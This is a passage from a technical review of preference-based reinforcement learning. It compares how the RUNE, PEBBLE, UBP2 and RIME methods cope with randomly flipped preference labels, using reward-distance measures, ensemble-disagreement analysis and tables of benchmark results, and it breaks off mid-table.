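An agent can fail because its reward model is wrong, or because it didn't learn to maximise a good one. Success rates alone don't separate these cases. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured how far the learned reward was from the true one, using the EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

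EPIC first removes shaping from both rewards, which is any added term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. Shaping changes the reward at individual steps but not which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation $c$ between the two rewards over a sample of steps and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. A perfect correlation gives 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a perfect negative correlation gives 1. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the distance. This suits preference learning, where comparisons don't determine a constant offset.

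On Door Open, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's and approached it faster. This supports the explanation that RUNE works by improving the reward model, not just by making the agent explore more.

The sample was less than ideal, though. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, but only if the sample covers the steps that the best policies take. Liang and colleagues sampled from a policy that acts at random. Random movements of a robot arm presumably seldom open a door, so the measurement says little about the reward near success. (Gleave and colleagues did find EPIC fairly insensitive to the choice of sample, and used random actions themselves.)

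*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises another objection, that removing the shaping involves scoring steps unlike any the reward model was trained on, because EPIC pairs states with next states that don't follow from them. That should matter less for RUNE, whose reward models take a state and an action as input but not the next state.

### Would exploring also correct mistakes?

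If disagreement marks the places where the reward model is unreliable, it's tempting to think that exploring those places would repair wrong labels too. The argument needs three premises:

1. A wrong label makes the reward models disagree about the behaviour in question.
2. The bonus then brings the agent back to that behaviour, which produces new clips of it.
3. The teacher labels the new clips well enough to outweigh the mistake.

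Liang and colleagues don't make this argument. Both the argument and the objections to it are analysis, not experimental findings.

When a wrong label is the only one covering some behaviour, all three models train on it, so their scores move towards it and become more alike. A correct label would lower their disagreement in the same way. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), which uses ensemble disagreement to guide an agent's exploration before it has any task, describes the same convergence in predictions of what will happen next.

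Resampling the labels for each model, as Christiano and colleagues did, changes this only a little. If each model trains on a random resample of the same size as the original set, it has about a 37% chance of missing any given label. With three models, there is about a 70% chance that only some have the label, and those models may then disagree with the rest. But a lone correct label divides the ensemble just as often, so the disagreement can't identify which labels are wrong.

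A repeated mistake is worse, because every model learns it, with or without resampling, and disagreement can't reveal an error that they all share.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* has a short formula for this. It concerns language-model judges and reward models, but the algebra applies to any ensemble. Write the error of model $j$ as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ models and the $u_j$ are independent errors of each one. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Then

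$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j).$$

The common error $c$ appears only in the first expression. With three models and $\operatorname{Var}(u_j) = 0.09$, the expected disagreement is 0.06 whatever the size of $c$. The variance of the mean's error is 0.03 without a common error, and 0.28 if the common error has a variance of 0.25.

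Detecting an error that all three models share requires information from outside the ensemble. If all three score a state 0.3 too high, their scores are the same as they would be if the state were worth 0.3 more and the models were correct.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries, then trained an ensemble on part of the data, using labels generated by the first model so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. RUNE's reward models start from random weights, so their disagreement may be a better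 guide to error. But the label noise in that experiment was random, and consistent mistakes would presumably weaken the correlation further.

Disagreement between reward models can reveal errors that come from gaps in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a language model trained to score well with one reward model didn't necessarily score better with another trained on the same data. When this happens, at least one of the two reward models must be wrong, and comparing them exposes the error. For robot control, *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that reward models are reliable only on behaviour similar to what their labels cover. Exploration can fill these gaps, which is enough to explain why RUNE did well with a perfect teacher.

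### When labels contradict each other

Random flips produce labels that conflict, and the models may then disagree for a reason that has nothing to do with missing labels.

The usual illustration of this problem is a television that shows static. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will watch it forever, because the next frame is unpredictable. Pathak and colleagues argue that using ensemble disagreement as the reward avoids this problem. Given enough samples, every model learns to predict the average frame, so the variance between the models falls even though each still mispredicts every frame. By the same reasoning, reward models trained on labels split 60 to 40 should all learn to predict 60%, and the bonus should fade.

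However, "enough samples" is a much stronger condition for RUNE. A model of the environment gets a new example with every step the agent takes. A reward model gets one only when the teacher answers a query, which happens a few thousand times in a whole run, and each answer concerns the sum of 50 scores. Until there are enough answers, three networks that see the labels in different batches may settle a contradiction in three different ways. RUNE would then send the agent to places where labels conflict, and another label there teaches less than usual. (The bonuses that RUNE competed with don't have this problem, since they don't depend on labels at all.)

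Gleave and Irving saw something similar when they let a program choose which 4,096 pairs to label from a pool of about 93,000. Choosing the pairs on which the model was least certain did no better than choosing at random. They conjecture that human answers to such pairs are close to random and so carry less information. Choosing the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most, which should in principle avoid pairs with near-random answers, did no better than random either.

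### Whether the agent comes back

In Pathak and colleagues' method, visiting a state lowers its bonus, because each visit adds training data. In RUNE, a visit doesn't produce a label, so between rounds of labels a state's bonus falls only with the slow decay of $\beta$, however often the agent goes there. When Liang and colleagues tested smaller budgets, they stopped asking for labels partway through training. After that point the reward models' disagreement is fixed, and only the decay keeps the agent from collecting a bonus for behaviour that nobody will label.

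Whether the teacher sees a mislabelled behaviour again depends on whether the wrong labels made its predicted reward too high or too low. If they make a bad behaviour score higher than everything else, the agent will do it constantly and fill the buffer with clips of it, and the teacher will probably see some of them. This also happens in PEBBLE, without RUNE's exploration bonus.

Now suppose the wrong labels lower the score of a good behaviour from 0.60 to 0.30, while the agent's usual behaviour scores 0.45. The agent needs a bonus of 0.15 to try the good behaviour, but the largest possible bonus is 0.058. It will mostly avoid the good behaviour, although SAC's policy is random enough to try it occasionally. The buffer still holds the old clips, but RUNE also chooses its queries by disagreement. If all three models learned the same mistake, RUNE will tend not to query the pairs that could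 reveal it.

### Whether the new labels are better

Suppose the agent does come back and the teacher labels the new clips. Under uniform flips at 20%, one label is right 80% of the time, the majority of three 90%, and the majority of five 94%, so more labels help. But if the teacher reverses this kind of pair 60% of the time, one label is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three 35%, and the majority of five 32%, so going back for more labels makes the majority less accurate.

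Even when flips are uniform, RUNE involves a trade-off because it spreads a fixed number of labels over more kinds of behaviour. Suppose there are 900 labels and a 20% flip rate. With nine labels for each of 100 kinds of comparison, the majority is wrong on about 2% of the kinds. With three labels for each of 300 kinds, it is wrong on about 10%. The wider spread can still be worthwhile, but only if the agent needs the other 200 kinds. When the teacher never errs, one label per kind is enough and a wider spread does almost no harm, so experiments with an error-free teacher can't measure this trade-off.

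The choice of which clips to compare also matters, because a comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards, while RUNE's bonus measures uncertainty about the reward of one step. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves, for language models, that an exploring policy can gather uninformative comparisons for a very long time if the other answer in each pair always comes from a fixed, poor policy. The paper proposes comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one. RUNE influences which clips exist, but the query rule it inherits from PEBBLE determines which clip an unfamiliar one is compared with.

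So the argument holds at best for scattered mistakes, where the models still disagree for some other reason and later labels are mostly right. Other researchers have since run RUNE with randomly flipped labels.

### UBP2: planning with three kinds of uncertainty

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extended RUNE's idea to an agent that plans. The agent learns a model of its environment's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. Before every action it imagines 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, keeps the 64 best, generates new sequences close to those, and repeats this six times. It then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan and starts again. It scores a plan of $H$ steps by

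$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the average predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the average predicted value, an estimate of all the reward after the plan ends. The three $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value. Their weights $\lambda$ are adjusted automatically during training instead of following a fixed decay schedule like RUNE's.

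UBP2 differs from RUNE in two other ways relevant to the objections above. It plans with these bonuses only while labels remain, then switches to an ordinary learned policy, so the agent stops seeking out uncertainty that no further labels will resolve. It also measures reward uncertainty with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is meant to separate disagreement between models from randomness that they all predict. In principle, the agent should then be less drawn to behavior that received contradictory labels.

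The rule for choosing queries is more surprising, because it can favor pairs on which the models agree. Each model predicts the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip of a pair, and the program picks the pairs with the highest mean plus standard deviation. Predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a score of 0.8, while three predictions of 0.99 give 0.99, so the program picks the second pair first. If the teacher makes occasional random errors, the rule might catch a mistake that all the models have learned, because it asks about pairs that disagreement sampling would skip. But a new wrong label on such a pair would change the models almost as much as a single label can.

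On ten Meta-World tasks, Nabail and colleagues averaged the success rate over all of training, so the score reflects learning speed as well as final performance. UBP2 reached 76.1%, the same planner without bonuses or the special query rule reached 62.6%, and RUNE reached 60.8%. RUNE beat UBP2 on only one task, pressing a coffee machine's button, with 90.4% against 86.2%.

Nabail and colleagues also removed UBP2's components one at a time, with five runs per task. The average fell to 69.3% without the query rule, 69.8% without dynamics uncertainty, and 74.3% without value uncertainty. Without reward uncertainty, the only component UBP2 shares with RUNE, it fell only to 75.5%. With so few runs, the smaller differences may be noise, and reward uncertainty might matter more in an agent with no other bonus. Still, this is a modest effect for the signal that RUNE relies on entirely.

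In another experiment, Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success on Drawer Open fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. They speculate that the uncertainty is useful for deciding what to explore but isn't a reliable measure of risk.

The UBP2 experiments didn't include wrong labels, because a simulated teacher gave every label according to the true reward. UBP2's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover consistent mistakes either, because it assumes the error in the predicted reward is never more than a fixed multiple of the model's uncertainty.

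## RUNE tested with randomly flipped labels

Two later studies ran both RUNE and plain PEBBLE with labels flipped uniformly at random, as B-Pref's Mistake teacher does. In principle, comparing the two methods shows the effect of RUNE's exploration bonus. RUNE did worse than PEBBLE on every task in one study and about equally well in the other.

### Lower averages on six tasks

Cheng and colleagues ran RUNE as a rival to their own method, RIME, which discards or reverses labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. They used three locomotion tasks and three manipulation tasks, with five flip rates up to 30% and ten runs of each method. For RUNE they give one average per task, over all five rates:

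| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | return | 692 ± 193 | 584 ± 272 |
| Cheetah | return | 605 ± 127 | 424 ± 205 |
| Quadruped | return | 209 ± 107 | 153 ± 131 |
| Button Press | success rate (%) | 50 ± 30 | 27 ± 19 |
| Sweep Into | success rate (%) | 19 ± 30 | 15 ± 19 |
| Hammer | success rate (%) | 26 ± 32 | 12 ± 19 |

The spreads are large compared with the gaps between the two methods, but they overstate the uncertainty. Each spread covers all five flip rates, so it includes the drop in performance that both methods show from the lowest rate to the highest. Even without correcting for this, if each average comes from fifty runs, the gap is more than twice its standard error on five of the tasks. The exception is Sweep Into, where both methods mostly fail.

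Cheng and colleagues tried all three decay rates from the original RUNE paper on each task and reported the best result. This tuning favoured RUNE, so it doesn't explain the gap.

They tested two other extensions of PEBBLE designed to need fewer labels, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, and both also scored below PEBBLE on all six tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing label efficiency makes methods rely too heavily on label quality. They write that some of these methods match or beat PEBBLE at low flip rates but become ineffective as the rate rises.

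They don't test this explanation, and it's less obvious for RUNE than for SURF. SURF trains partly on its reward model's own predictions for unlabelled pairs, so one wrong label can produce others. RUNE creates no extra labels, so the only way it could depend more on label quality is through its effect on where the agent explores.

### Results at each flip rate

If flips hurt RUNE more than PEBBLE, RUNE should fall further behind as the flip rate rises. An average over five rates can't show this. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, report each rate separately, on the same six tasks, with five runs per setting. Their main subject is mistakes that follow a pattern, but they include uniform flips as the reference. These are the final returns on one locomotion task and one manipulation task:

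| Task | Flip rate | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 10% | 652 ± 84 | 635 ± 55 | 655 ± 64 |
| Cheetah | 20% | 555 ± 79 | 584 ± 74 | 632 ± 40 |
| Cheetah | 30% | 473 ± 83 | 466 ± 77 | 456 ± 158 |
| Cheetah | 40% | 309 ± 102 | 234 ± 145 | 296 ± 70 |
| Button Press | 10% | 3,806 ± 115 | 2,216 ± 1,061 | 2,569 ± 796 |
| Button Press | 20% | 3,395 ± 325 | 1,103 ± 516 | 565 ± 365 |
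| Button Press | 30% | 2,782 ± 499 | 259 ± 143 | 234 ± 205 |
| Button Press | 40% | 1,238 ± 934 | 237 ± 131 | 184 ± 153 |

(The Button Press figures are returns too, so they can't be set against the success rates in the previous table.)

On Cheetah the three methods are hard to tell apart, and all of them lose more than half their return as the flip rate rises from 10% to 40%. Li and colleagues say that RUNE tends to be the most stable of the methods they tested on this task, but they are judging across eight kinds of mistake. With uniform flips alone, RUNE's return averages 510 over the four rates, compared with 497 for RIME and 480 for PEBBLE. That lead is too small to mean much with five runs.

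On Button Press with 20% of labels flipped, RUNE's score was about half of PEBBLE's and a sixth of RIME's. RIME's lead over RUNE is clear, at about thirteen times its standard error. PEBBLE's lead over RUNE is only 1.9 times its standard error, and RUNE scored higher than PEBBLE with 10% of labels flipped.

Across six tasks and four flip rates, RUNE had a higher average than PEBBLE in 12 of 24 comparisons. It led on three tasks at 10% flips, four at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, so there is no sign that the gap widens with the flip rate. RUNE led more often in locomotion (8 of 12 comparisons) than in manipulation (4 of 12). Only one of the 24 gaps is more than twice its standard error. It was on Hammer at 40% flips, where PEBBLE earned 468 and RUNE 417. Chance alone would produce about one such gap in 24 comparisons.

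### Why the two studies differ

Both teams measured performance on locomotion tasks by the true return, so those results can be compared. PEBBLE performed about the same in both studies, while RUNE did better in the later one, by Li and colleagues, especially on Cheetah. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, PEBBLE's return in the later study is 654 on Walker, 562 on Cheetah and 191 on Quadruped, each within 10% of the average that Cheng and colleagues report. RUNE's averages on the same tasks are 630, 581 and 193 in the later study, compared with 584, 424 and 153 in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

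One difference between the two studies is the number of labels. Cheng and colleagues used 500 labels on Walker and Cheetah at flip rates below 20%, and 1,000 at 20% and above. They also doubled the budget at 20% on the other tasks, and on Hammer they doubled it again at 30%, to 80,000. Li and colleagues used each task's largest budget at every flip rate, so at 10% their agents had two to four times as many labels as Cheng's.

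Extra labels could explain the discrepancy only if they helped RUNE much more than PEBBLE, which would be odd for a method designed to work with few labels.

The changing label budget makes the averages in the earlier study harder to interpret because it hides part of the harm from flips. In a separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE's return on Walker with 500 labels fell from 749 at 10% flips to 490 at 20%. With 1,000 labels at 20% flips, the return was 656, so doubling the budget recovered about 64% of the loss. By Yu's rule, keeping the same ratio of signal to scatter takes about 1.8 times as many labels when flips rise from 10% to 20%, and four times as many when they rise from 10% to 30%, so doubling the labels roughly offsets the first increase but not the second.

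Differences in code may matter more. Cheng and colleagues ran each competing method from its published repository, so RUNE and PEBBLE came from different repositories. Any difference between the two programs besides the exploration bonus would then look like an effect of the bonus. Li and colleagues used RIME as their test bed.

The decay rates also make it doubtful that the bonus caused the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues settled on the fastest decay, $\rho = 0.001$, for Walker, with new labels only every 20,000 steps. With those settings, RUNE is practically the same as PEBBLE from the second round of labels onwards, yet it scored 108 points lower than PEBBLE.

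On Button Press they used $\rho = 0.0001$, with a round of labels every 5,000 steps and 200 rounds in all. The bonus is close to zero after 20 rounds, when the teacher has given a tenth of the labels. It could still do lasting damage if it leads the agent early on into habits that later labels don't correct. But for Walker, at least, chance or a difference in the code seems a more likely cause.

The later study's list of settings does not include a decay rate for RUNE. If Li and colleagues also used $\rho = 0.001$, then RUNE and PEBBLE performed similarly because they were nearly the same algorithm, and the twelve-to-twelve split provides little evidence about exploration under wrong labels.

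### RUNE's results without flips

A method can score lower under flips without being more sensitive to them, because it may have been behind already. To separate the two, one needs RUNE's score with error-free labels, and neither study reports it. (Cheng and colleagues did run PEBBLE, Meta-Reward-Net and RIME with an error-free teacher, but not RUNE.)

The original results from Liang and colleagues are a poor baseline for judging how flipped labels affect RUNE, because another team couldn't match those scores even with perfect labels. RUNE led PEBBLE on Sweep Into by 100% to 80% in the original results and was slightly behind it in Cheng and colleagues' tests with flipped labels, but most of the drop was common to both methods.

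That team's paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, compares RUNE with PEBBLE over ten runs each. Its score is the normalised return averaged over the whole of training, so slow learning lowers it. With an error-free teacher the results were:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 0.76 ± 0.20 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |
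| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 1.10 ± 0.20 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 ± 0.26 | 0.45 ± 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |

RUNE trailed PEBBLE on Cheetah and Button Press, which are also the two tasks with the clearest gaps in the study by Cheng and colleagues. On Cheetah, RUNE's score was 71% of PEBBLE's with perfect labels in this study and 70% with flipped labels in Cheng and colleagues' study, so the flips may not have contributed to the gap they found.

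On Button Press, RUNE must have been well behind PEBBLE before the flip rate reached 20%, which doesn't fit the account of a method that keeps up at low rates and then collapses. In their separate experiments with PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues found success rates of 26% at 20% flips and 22% at 30%, so RUNE had little room to fall behind at the higher rates. Even if RUNE failed completely at 20%, 25% and 30%, its average of 27% over five rates would mean an average of 68% at the two lower rates, and any success at the higher rates would reduce that figure. PEBBLE averaged about 89% at the two lower rates. This figure is approximate because PEBBLE's separate results come from five runs and I assumed that its success rate at 25% flips was midway between those at 20% and 30%.

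Quadruped provides the best evidence that flipped labels may remove a real advantage of RUNE. RUNE scored twice as high as PEBBLE there with perfect labels, but 27% lower than PEBBLE in the flipped-label study by Cheng and colleagues. However, the perfect-label comparison used 500 labels, while the flipped-label study used 2,000 or 4,000. PEBBLE reached 0.94 with 2,000 perfect labels, so RUNE's advantage may disappear with a larger budget even without flips. Li and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well on Quadruped with flipped labels.

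*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* also averages scores over four teachers, one of which reverses 10% of its answers. RUNE averaged 0.46 and PEBBLE 0.53. With the perfect teacher alone, both averaged 0.46 over ten combinations of task and budget. Imperfect labels may therefore hurt RUNE more than PEBBLE, but the two averages cover different label budgets, and the paper's tables don't give a separate score for RUNE with flipped labels.

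RUNE didn't clearly beat PEBBLE at any flip rate that Li and colleagues tested, and on Button Press it fell far short of RIME, so the exploration bonus gave no visible protection against uniform flips. It is still unclear whether flips hurt RUNE more than they hurt PEBBLE. Settling this would require running RUNE's own code with the bonus on and off, at 0% flips and at several higher rates, with the same number of labels throughout and a decay rate slow enough for the bonus to last beyond the first few rounds.

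## RIME: discarding or reversing suspect labels

RIME outperformed PEBBLE and RUNE by a wide margin on Button Press because it checks labels before the reward model trains on them. Cheng and colleagues, who presented RIME at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, added a filter to PEBBLE's algorithm. The filter discards labels that conflict with the reward model's own predictions, or reverses them if the conflict is extreme.

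### The small-loss rule

The idea comes from image classification and relies on networks learning simple patterns before they memorise individual examples, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported. If most labels are right, a partly trained network has learned what the correct labels have in common, so wrong labels stand out by their high loss. The small-loss rule treats low-loss labels as correct and the rest as suspect.

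Loss helps identify wrong labels for only part of the training. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Co-teaching* that the network has to be fairly reliable before its losses are informative, and that with enough training it fits the wrong labels too. Their method keeps nearly every label at the start and drops more as training goes on. It needs the flip rate, or an estimate of it, to decide how many to drop. RIME doesn't need the flip rate because it sets a limit on the loss itself.

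For a label that names a winner, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 3.0 at 5%. (Cheng and colleagues write their rule in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between label and prediction, which is the same number for such labels.)

Their theorem gives the smallest loss that a reversed label can have. Suppose that the loss on correctly labelled pairs never exceeds $\rho$. Then the loss on any reversed label is at least

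$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + O(\rho^2).$$

A loss of at most $\rho$ means the model gives the correct choice a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. That leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong choice, so a label recording the wrong choice has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$. Expanding this for small $\rho$ gives the formula on the right.

The assumption is strong. With $\rho = 0.1$, the model must already assign the better segment a probability of at least 90.5% on every correctly labelled pair. The proof also applies this figure to pairs with reversed labels, where the model was trained only on the wrong label and may have memorised it. If $\rho$ is above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the bound falls below $\rho$, so a correct label can have a higher loss than a reversed one.

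### From the theorem to a filter

RIME turns the bound into a threshold, $\tau_{\text{base}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in all the experiments. At $\rho = 0.1$ the threshold is about 2.35. A separate, fixed threshold of $3\ln 10 \approx 6.91$ decides which labels to reverse. Before any further adjustment, RIME then sorts the labels like this:

| Probability the model gives to the recorded choice | Loss | What RIME does |
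|---|---|---|
| above 9.5% | below 2.35 | trains on the label |
| 0.1% to 9.5% | 2.35 to 6.91 | leaves the label out |
| below 0.1% | above 6.91 | reverses the label and trains on it |

RIME stores every label as the teacher gave it and sorts them all again at later updates, so as the model changes, RIME can still use a label it left out earlier.

Computing the true $\rho$ would require knowing which labels are correct, so RIME instead uses the largest loss among the labels it trained on at the last update. It starts with $\rho$ at infinity. The threshold grows without limit as $\rho$ does, so the first round of training should use every label, including the wrong ones.

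In practice the filter is much stricter than the example with $\rho = 0.1$ suggests. Cheng and colleagues report that, with 30% of labels flipped, the threshold settled at a loss of 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to the model giving the recorded label a probability of 38% and 49%. By the end of training on Button Press, RIME was leaving out nearly every label whose recorded winner the model scored lower than the loser.

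A low threshold is expected at such flip rates. When 30% of labels are wrong, a model that reproduces the observed frequencies gives the correct choice a probability of 70%. Its loss on correct labels is 0.36, and the theorem then puts the loss on reversed labels at 1.2. These losses are much closer together than at $\rho = 0.1$, where they are 0.1 and 2.35.

### Tolerance for unfamiliar clips

The reward model may predict badly on the new behaviour that the agent keeps producing, even when the teacher labels it correctly. RIME therefore adds a tolerance term:

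$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses across labels, and the weight $\beta_t$ (unrelated to the weight of RUNE's bonus) falls linearly from 3 to 1. Cheng and colleagues reason that unfamiliar clips make the losses fluctuate, so a large $s$ suggests that the model is uncertain and that RIME should keep more labels. On the locomotion tasks, $\beta_t$ reaches 1 after 60 steps of the schedule. Training the reward model on Walker takes roughly 150 to 200 such steps.

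Cheng and colleagues also tried replacing the spread with ensemble disagreement, the signal that RUNE uses for exploration. This did worse on Walker with 30% of labels flipped. They suggest that disagreement fluctuates sharply whenever new labels arrive, causing the filter to accept too many of them.

Wrong labels also widen the spread of the losses, which can raise the threshold enough for RIME to keep them. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, correct labels have a loss of 0.1, and wrong ones have a loss of 4. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the spread is 1.17 and the threshold at $\beta_t = 1$ is 3.52, so RIME drops the wrong labels. If 30% are flipped, the spread is 1.79 and the threshold is 4.14, so RIME keeps them. If their loss is still near 4 at the next update, $\rho$ rises to 4, the base threshold falls to 0.61, and RIME drops them.

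### The warm start

PEBBLE first explores without labels. When this stage ends, it keeps the policy but starts with an untrained reward model and resets the Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. Cheng and colleagues found that performance then drops sharply, which is especially harmful when labels are noisy. The new Q-network learns from a biased reward and steers the policy away from what the policy learned during exploration.

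Errors in the reward can grow in the Q-network, because it adds up rewards over many future steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average error of $\delta$ per step in the reward leads to an average error of at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the Q-values, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $100\delta$.

RIME also trains the reward model during the exploration stage. It takes PEBBLE's reward for reaching unfamiliar states, subtracts the mean, divides by three standard deviations, clips the result between −1 and 1, and trains the reward model to predict it. When labels arrive, the policy, the Q-network and the reward model all fit the same reward, so RIME can keep all three. On Walker and Quadruped with 30% of labels flipped, performance dropped less and the agents recovered faster.

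The warm start is also meant to help the filter, which depends on having a roughly sensible reward model from the beginning. A model trained to predict novelty may not provide that, because the teacher judges how well the agent walks or hammers, not how novel its behavior is.

### RIME against PEBBLE

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE in the same experiments as RUNE, with six tasks, five flip rates and ten runs of each method. These are the averages over all five rates:

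| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | return | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah | return | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped | return | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press | success rate (%) | 50 ± 30 | 86 ± 23 |
| Sweep Into | success rate (%) | 19 ± 30 | 52 ± 43 |
| Hammer | success rate (%) | 26 ± 32 | 42 ± 42 |

RIME led clearly on four tasks and more narrowly on Hammer, where the gap was about twice its standard error. It made no difference on Cheetah.

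Li and colleagues reran RIME with uniform flips and only partly reproduced its lead. On Quadruped at 30% flips they obtained a return of 313, close to the 301 that Cheng and colleagues report. On Walker at 30%, with the same 1,000 labels, they obtained 363 instead of 741, a gap of almost four standard errors. RIME's return on Walker in their study, averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, was 614, slightly below PEBBLE's 654. Its average return on Quadruped was 405, about twice PEBBLE's. These results and their Button Press results confirm a large benefit on some tasks but not on Walker.

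Tuning could explain part of the discrepancy. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME's settings on Walker with 30% of labels flipped, the same condition in which the later result fell short, and found its performance sensitive to the weight of the tolerance term. They list the extra settings among RIME's limitations.

A filter could also do harm when there are no wrong labels to remove. Cheng and colleagues checked this with four of B-Pref's other teachers, including the error-free Oracle, on four tasks with five runs each. The filter did no visible harm with the Oracle. RIME scored 959 on Walker against PEBBLE's 877 and 56% on Hammer against PEBBLE's 37%, and the two methods scored about the same on Quadruped and Button Press.

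The RIME experiments left out the Stoc teacher, which chooses between two segments at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities and would have been a harder test. If Stoc prefers the better segment 70% of the time, the other 30% of its labels reflect how close the segments are, rather than reversals of a correct label. A filter as strict as the one used on Button Press would remove most of that 30% and push the two segments' scores apart.

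### Other ways to limit a wrong label's effect

Cheng and colleagues also added four existing remedies for wrong labels to PEBBLE, and compared them with RIME at 30% flips:

- **Label smoothing** softens each label slightly, as in B-Pref's earlier test.
- **Absolute-error loss** uses $|y - P|$ in place of the cross-entropy.
- **Truncated cross-entropy** keeps only the first four terms of a series for the cross-entropy, so that no label can contribute more than about 2.08.
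- **Adaptive denoising training** drops the labels with the highest losses. The share it drops grows during training, up to a limit of 30%.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press (%) | Hammer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22 ± 14 | 9 ± 5 |
| with label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28 ± 21 | 4 ± 2 |
| with truncated cross-entropy | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36 ± 35 | 20 ± 31 |
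| with absolute-error loss | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71 ± 31 | 18 ± 27 |
| with adaptive denoising | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74 ± 21 | 38 ± 26 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80 ± 28 | 59 ± 42 |

(PEBBLE's 125 on Quadruped matches its result with 2,000 labels in another of the paper's experiments. With 4,000 labels, the number RIME had, it scored 165.)

Label smoothing had almost no effect, as in B-Pref. The absolute-error loss reduces the influence of a wrong label far more, because its derivative with respect to the score difference has size $P(1-P)$ whether the label is correct or reversed. When the model gives the better segment a probability of 95%, either label produces a gradient of size 0.0475, so one correct label is enough to balance a wrong one, whereas cross-entropy requires nineteen.

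There is also a proof that uniform flips don't move the optimum of this loss, from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. With two possible labels, the losses for the two always add up to 1. If $L$ is the expected loss on correct labels, the expected loss after flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon(1-L) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)L.$$

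As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, whatever minimises $L$ also minimises this, though the proof assumes unlimited data. The small gradient also makes mistakes slower to correct. If the model is 95% confident in the wrong answer, a correct label gives a gradient of size 0.0475 with respect to the logit, compared with 0.95 under cross-entropy. The loss is also lowest when every prediction is 0% or 100%, so the model doesn't learn from it how much better one segment is than another. That may be one reason the loss did well on Button Press but hardly helped on Walker.

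Adaptive denoising comes closest to RIME, and the table doesn't clearly show which is better. RIME's average is higher on all four tasks, but each gap is less than twice its standard error, even if every figure averages ten runs. Each method also had an advantage the other lacked. Adaptive denoising's 30% limit on dropped labels happens to equal the true flip rate, which RIME isn't given. RIME had the warm start, which adaptive denoising could have used too.

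### Which parts of RIME matter

To see what each part contributes, Cheng and colleagues ran RIME with some parts removed, five times per setting. These are the results with 30% of labels flipped:

| Warm start | Drops suspect labels | Reverses extreme ones | Walker | Button Press (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 431 ± 157 | 22 ± 14 |
| yes | no | no | 483 ± 144 | 26 ± 16 |
| no | yes | yes | 457 ± 190 | 65 ± 27 |
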